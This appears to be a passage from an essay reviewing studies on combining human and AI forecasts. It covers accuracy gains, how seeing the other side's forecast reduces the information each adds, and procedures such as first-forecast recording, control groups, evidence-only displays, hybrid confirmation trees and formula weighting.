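Adding the models improved the outside forecast by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), although even the best model alone was 25% worse than the outside forecast. The weights for each question were based only on earlier questions, so the improvement does not come from fitting the answers. On a later held-out set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but its interval included zero.

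The same numbers also allow a rough estimate of what people add to models. Adding the outside forecasts to the four models lowered their Brier score by 16%, from 0.0873 to 0.0732. That reduction of 0.0141 is more than five times the reduction from adding the models to the outside forecasts. Part of the gain came from news, which people could read and these models could not, and part came from the statistical formulas. A current model with a search tool would probably gain less.

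Models clearly improved forecasts from Manifold and from the forecasting crowds, but on Polymarket, where people bet real money, the gain was 0.0004 and could have been zero. The models' combined weight was about 0.20 on questions with the fewest participants relative to others from the same source, and 0.03 on those with the most. Perhaps forecasts from large markets already reflect the information a model would add, but the researchers point out that participation does not measure accuracy and that people were not randomly assigned to markets.

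The technical report on *AIA Forecaster*, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, found the same pattern in 2025 with a much stronger forecaster that searches the news. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. The traders had not seen the system's forecasts when they set the prices, although some may have used other models. The system could have found market prices in its searches, but merely copying them would not have made the combination more accurate than the market. Since the market was more accurate than the system, adding people's bets would also have improved the system's forecasts.

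Byun and Wilder obtained a similar gain on one of their two datasets when they combined human forecasts with GPT-5's. On the 43 survey experiments, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.00524 after calibration, and adding GPT-5's predictions reduced it by 3%, to 0.00510. On ForecastBench, where the reported human scores suggest a fault in the data, adding GPT-5's predictions made no visible difference. Earlier researchers had collected the human forecasts before GPT-5 existed, so none of the forecasters had seen its predictions.

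When Byun and Wilder told the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments, its mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But its errors now tended to go in the opposite direction from people's, with a correlation of −0.34 instead of 0.22, and the combined error fell to 0.00490, 6% lower than for people alone. The improvement is small and this was one of several sets of instructions they tried, so it may not hold up in other studies.

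Byun and Wilder designed their combination for a decision maker who doesn't know how accurate the model is and wants a guarantee of doing no worse than before. This caution may have kept their gains small. A small weight on the model is safe if human and model errors tend to offset each other, but if the errors go together, the model must have been shown to be accurate enough to outweigh the shared mistakes. Someone with a long record of resolved questions can estimate the best weight directly and may get more out of the same forecasts. Byun and Wilder also cite Hewitt and colleagues, who collected the human forecasts for the survey experiments and found that people and AI each had independent information about the true effects.

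*The strategic foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) is a possible counterexample, since adding human judgement there reportedly lowered accuracy. People may have had nothing to add, or their forecasts may have been given too much weight. If a model's forecast has an error variance of 0.25 and an independent human forecast has an error variance of 1, their plain average has an error variance of 0.3125, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the human forecast a weight of 0.2 reduces this to 0.20. The same human forecasts can therefore lower or raise accuracy depending on their weight, and only a test that estimates the weight can rule out useful information in them.

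### What happens when one side sees the other's number?

Tiwari and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test of assisted forecasting, but with the roles reversed. They asked the models the same 4,974 questions again after showing them the outside forecast.

| | Models had not seen the outside forecast | Models had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Average distance from the outside forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
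| Correlation with the outside forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Improvement from adding the models | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Giving the models the outside forecast made them more accurate but cut their contribution to the combined forecast by 53%. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement.

Convergence by itself can't explain the loss. If every model had moved a fixed share of the way to the outside forecast, its disagreements with that forecast would have become smaller but no less informative, and giving them a larger weight would have made up for the difference. The models must have changed in a less regular way, perhaps by moving further on some questions than on others or by reasoning differently once they had a number to start from. The researchers consider the result consistent with imitation but do not claim it was the only cause.

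People who see a model's forecast might react in the same way, so that their individual forecasts improve but add less to the model's own. But a person who has followed an issue for years may respond to a number quite differently from a language model. SAGE's forecasters gave the machine forecast a weight of only about 0.14, so if they apply that weight consistently, their forecasts still mostly reflect their own views.

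### Has anyone run the test on assisted forecasts?

None of these combination studies used forecasts from people known to have consulted the model, and the main published experiments with assistants did not report whether the assisted forecasts added anything to the model's own. Somebody may have tested this elsewhere.

Lippert and colleagues' data on the Auckland students would allow a first attempt. The data include the students' predictions from before and after they used the chatbot, and 50 sets of predictions from GPT-4 alone. A researcher could combine the students' average first predictions with GPT-4's, measure the gain, then repeat this with their final predictions. A smaller gain from the final predictions would suggest that the group lost some of its own information by consulting the model. The web-search group would again serve as the comparison.

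Ming's pilot has the models' own forecasts and those of people who used the models, but no forecasts those people made beforehand. A researcher could check whether the assisted forecasts improved on the models', but not whether the same people would have added more without assistance. The researcher would also have to rule out that participants had copied the Polymarket price. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, but has expert medians for only six events.

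These datasets are all far too small to detect a modest contribution. Detecting a gain as small as Tiwari and colleagues' with 80% power would take about 2,200 questions, judging by the uncertainty in their results. A gain twice as large would need roughly a quarter as many, if results varied as much from question to question. Ming's pilot had 30 questions, the Auckland experiment had 24 effects from a single study, and Schoenegger and colleagues' trial had six questions.

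## How can forecasts be collected so that the human contribution stays visible?

An organiser who saves only assisted forecasts usually can't work out what people knew without the model. To avoid this, the organiser can record each person's forecast before showing the model's, give a randomly chosen group no access to the model, show people the model's evidence but not its forecast, or collect human and model forecasts separately and combine them with a formula.

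| Procedure | What it preserves | Main cost | Tests on forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast before the model's | Each person's own view and how far they then moved | Extra work, and the first forecast may be careless | Auckland students, city manager game |
| Random group without access | An unassisted crowd to compare with the assisted one | Fewer people with assistance, and some may use a model secretly | SAGE, Ming's pilot |
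| Evidence without the number | A forecast that people worked out themselves | Everyone may miss the same facts | Only partial tests |
| Separate forecasts, combined by formula | Both forecasts in full | People learn nothing from the model | Several studies of resolved questions |

### Recording a first forecast

Only this procedure shows how each individual's forecast changed. The organiser also gets an unassisted first forecast from everybody, and can then run the added-information test on both sets of forecasts.

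People who know they will see a model forecast may put less effort into their initial forecast. Suppose a forecaster would say 40% after some thought, but enters 50% because she expects to revise it anyway. She then sees a model forecast of 30% and settles on 37%. Her weight of advice is 0.3 if measured from 40%, but 0.65 if measured from the 50% she entered. Her carelessness makes the model look more influential than it was and the unassisted crowd look less informed.

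Payment can discourage careless first forecasts. After the outcome is known, an organiser could pick either the first or the final forecast at random and score only that one. A careless first forecast would then cost the forecaster as much as a careless final one. The city manager game instead based most of the score on the final forecast.

Writing down a first forecast may also make people reluctant to change it, so they might move less towards the model's forecast in the experiment than in ordinary use. To check, an organiser could ask only a random half of the participants for a first forecast. If that half's final forecasts were further from the model's than the other half's, writing down a first forecast probably made people move less.

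### Keeping a group without access

A randomly selected group that forecasts without the model shows what the assisted forecasters would probably have said without it. This group can be fairly small if it only has to supply an unassisted aggregate. With an error correlation of 0.2, 100 forecasters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and 20 forecasters to about 4.2, so an unassisted group of 20 out of 100 would keep most of the crowd's accuracy. Measuring the model's effect on individuals would take a larger group.

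Keeping the group unassisted is much harder. Forecasters in SAGE, which ran in 2019, had no chatbots to consult, but today even top forecasters use AI to find information. If 30% of the group secretly consult the model, and use it just as people with permission do, the measured difference between the groups will be only 70% of the true difference. A study might then underestimate the model's effect because both groups used it.

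Removing suspected users afterwards would not fix this. People who break the rule may be keener or less sure of themselves, so the remaining group would no longer be random. A better approach is to keep everyone in the analysis and ask whether they consulted a model, with no penalty for admitting it. If the answers are honest, the organiser can correct for the dilution (in the example, by dividing the measured difference by 0.7). Researchers can supervise people in a laboratory, as the Auckland team did, but a public forecasting platform can't.

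### Showing the evidence without the number

The organiser can show people the articles, past frequencies and arguments that a model supplies but hide the model's forecast, so that people have to choose a number themselves. The organiser must also remove phrases such as "almost certain", which would reveal the forecast.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took a similar precaution in *ForecastGym*, where the forecasters are language models. From 14 September 2026 they saved the results that four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions. Once the outcomes were known, they had models forecast from the saved results, but hid any result that showed the question's own market price, because a model could have copied it.

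Their results show that the choice of evidence can strongly affect a forecast. Changing the search service changed the Brier score of one model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models reading the same evidence were only 0.027 apart. In one case, all four search services returned sales projections of at most 46,000 for an album's first week. The market probability of more than 50,000 sales was 99%, and the album sold 61,000. People who relied on those search results would probably all have underestimated sales, even if none of them had seen a model's forecast.

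Giving forecasters results from different services might reduce such shared errors. Four out of five of the pages that Tao and colleagues collected appeared in only one service's results. But all the services can miss the same thing, as the album shows.

Hiding the machine forecast also reduces accuracy if that forecast is good. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a group on SAGE that saw data series and newspaper articles but no model predictions. People who could also see the machine forecast did somewhat better. This is the closest that a forecasting experiment has come to testing the procedure. Ming's answer-withholding model is the nearest equivalent with a chat assistant, but its users came from a separate pool.

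An experiment on fake hotel reviews suggests that withholding a program's verdict can greatly reduce people's accuracy. Participants had to spot reviews that people had written to deceive, and without help they were right 51% of the time. A program that was right 87% of the time highlighted important words or showed similar examples, and some participants also saw its verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the results, comparing participants who saw the verdict and those who didn't with the same baseline. Its figures imply that adding the verdict to the same explanation raised accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points. Highlighted words provide much less evidence than a set of news articles, so the loss in forecasting could be smaller.

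### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

*Beyond AI advice* is mainly about a way to combine separate judgements called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Suppose that each person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

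$$ha+h(1-a)h+(1-h)ah$$

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, and the second person has to judge 38% of cases.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). On four of the datasets the interval included zero, so the tree's advantage there is uncertain.

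This is because people can't distinguish good advice from bad well enough and take too little of it. The researchers looked at cases where the AI disagreed with the person.

| When the AI disagreed with the person | Share of all cases | Right in the end, with advice | Right in the end, with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice switched to it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but they mostly kept their own answer either way. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI more than twice as often. They also sided with a wrong AI more often, but the AI was right more often than wrong. The tree's advantage in the top row adds about 7.8 points (0.21 × 37), and its disadvantage in the bottom row subtracts about 4.3 (0.13 × 33). The net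 gain of 3.5 points is close to the pooled estimate.

The tree was usually still more accurate than people who saw the AI's reasons. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 versions, and the tree was more accurate in 11 of them. It was less accurate in three, all from the hotel-review experiment, where a tie-breaker was little better than chance.

Some of the tree's gain may come from the extra person, because the tree uses a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person works alone. The researchers also simulated the tree by pairing judgements that people had already made. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might treat it differently.

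The tree's main limitation for forecasting is that it needs yes-or-no answers. If a person gives an event a 55% chance and the model gives it 95%, the tree counts both as "yes" and treats them as agreeing. Its output is also just "yes", although somebody deciding how much insurance to buy would want to know whether that means 55% or 95%.

The companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, does include forecasts. Berger and colleagues took 52 questions from SAGE's tournament and 422 from ForecastBench, and converted probabilities above 50% to "yes" and those below to "no". The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 10.4 points on the first set and 4.5 on the second, but less accurate than the machine alone on both. The tree can be more accurate than both people and the machine when they are about equally accurate and their errors are not too similar, but here the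 machine's lead over the people was too large. The paper does not compare the tree with forecasters who saw the machine's advice, so the tree's advantage over giving people that advice remains untested on forecasting.

### Models that saw the human forecast

In the winter of 2023–24, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, in which models received people's forecasts as advice. The experiment, the second study in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude 2, two of the strongest models of the time, for a range of probabilities on each question and used the midpoint as the forecast. They then gave each model the human crowd's median forecast and asked it to revise its answer if appropriate. They repeated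 this procedure to get three runs per question from each model.

| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the human median | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing it | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved significantly after they were given the human forecast, by 17% and 28% according to the abstract. (The rounded scores suggest 32% for Claude 2, but unrounded ones could give 28%.) Simply averaging each model's initial forecast with the human one was more accurate still, even though the models' responses explained how they weighed the human forecast.

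The evidence for that last comparison is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and their test used 93 pairs of forecasts from only 31 questions. If a model's three answers to a question were nearly the same, the result for GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, and the result for Claude 2 would be borderline.

The paper also doesn't give the human median's own score on these questions, so it does not show whether the models contributed anything. Averaging helps more when the forecasts are further apart. Given the scores in the table, averaging the human median with a model's forecast could have beaten the median alone only if the two were typically about 40 points apart for Claude 2, or about 28 for GPT-4. Gaps that large seem unlikely, at least for Claude 2, so the human median was probably more accurate than either model's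 revised forecast. If so, the models would have done best by moving most of the way to the median.

I found no exact repeat with newer models, but two studies from 2026 are similar. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, seeing the outside forecast made models more accurate but cut their contribution to the combined forecast by about half. Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price and let it place simulated bets. The model kept about half of its disagreement with the market. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so it too would have done better by copying the price.

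People may handle a number differently. Still, the two models in the 2024 study and the people in *Beyond AI advice* apparently made the same mistake of holding on to their own answer when the other source was usually better. An organiser who collects both forecasts separately doesn't have to rely on the person or the model to give the other's forecast the right weight.

### Combining separate forecasts by formula

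Researchers have tested this procedure on far more forecasting questions than the other three, mostly by combining forecasts after the events. In the *AIA Forecaster* report, the mix that beat a heavily traded prediction market gave about a third of the weight to the AI system. On ForecastBench's market questions, the same method gave most of the weight to the system, and adding the market price made the forecast slightly worse. A weight that works for one source of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

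Sometimes one source should get almost no weight in a combined forecast. Tao and colleagues found that even a mix weighted toward the market did worse than the market alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, adding human judgement to the best model's predictions about new ventures lowered accuracy, but that study used simple averaging and voting, which can't give a poor forecast less weight.

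When forecasts are collected separately, people also lose whatever they would have learned from the model. Someone who confuses Bitcoin's hash rate with its price will submit a useless forecast, and no formula can recover the forecast she would have made after a short conversation with the model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* leaves open whether people and models would do better by working together than by having their finished predictions combined.

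An organiser can keep most of the human contribution visible by collecting one forecast before the forecaster talks to the model and another afterwards. A formula can then combine these two forecasts with the model's own, using weights estimated from past questions. This is more work for the forecasters, and estimating three weights instead of two requires more resolved questions.

Forecasters kept away from the model can still talk to each other. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* contrasts human panels that answer once, without discussion, with prediction markets, where traders react to news and to each other's bets. Crowds of models have matched such panels, but the models' average forecast in that study had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), even allowing for the market's more recent information. If an organiser isolates every forecaster to protect independence, the human forecasts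 may be too weak to add much. Forecasters who share what they know before anyone uses a chatbot could produce a better human forecast for the formula.
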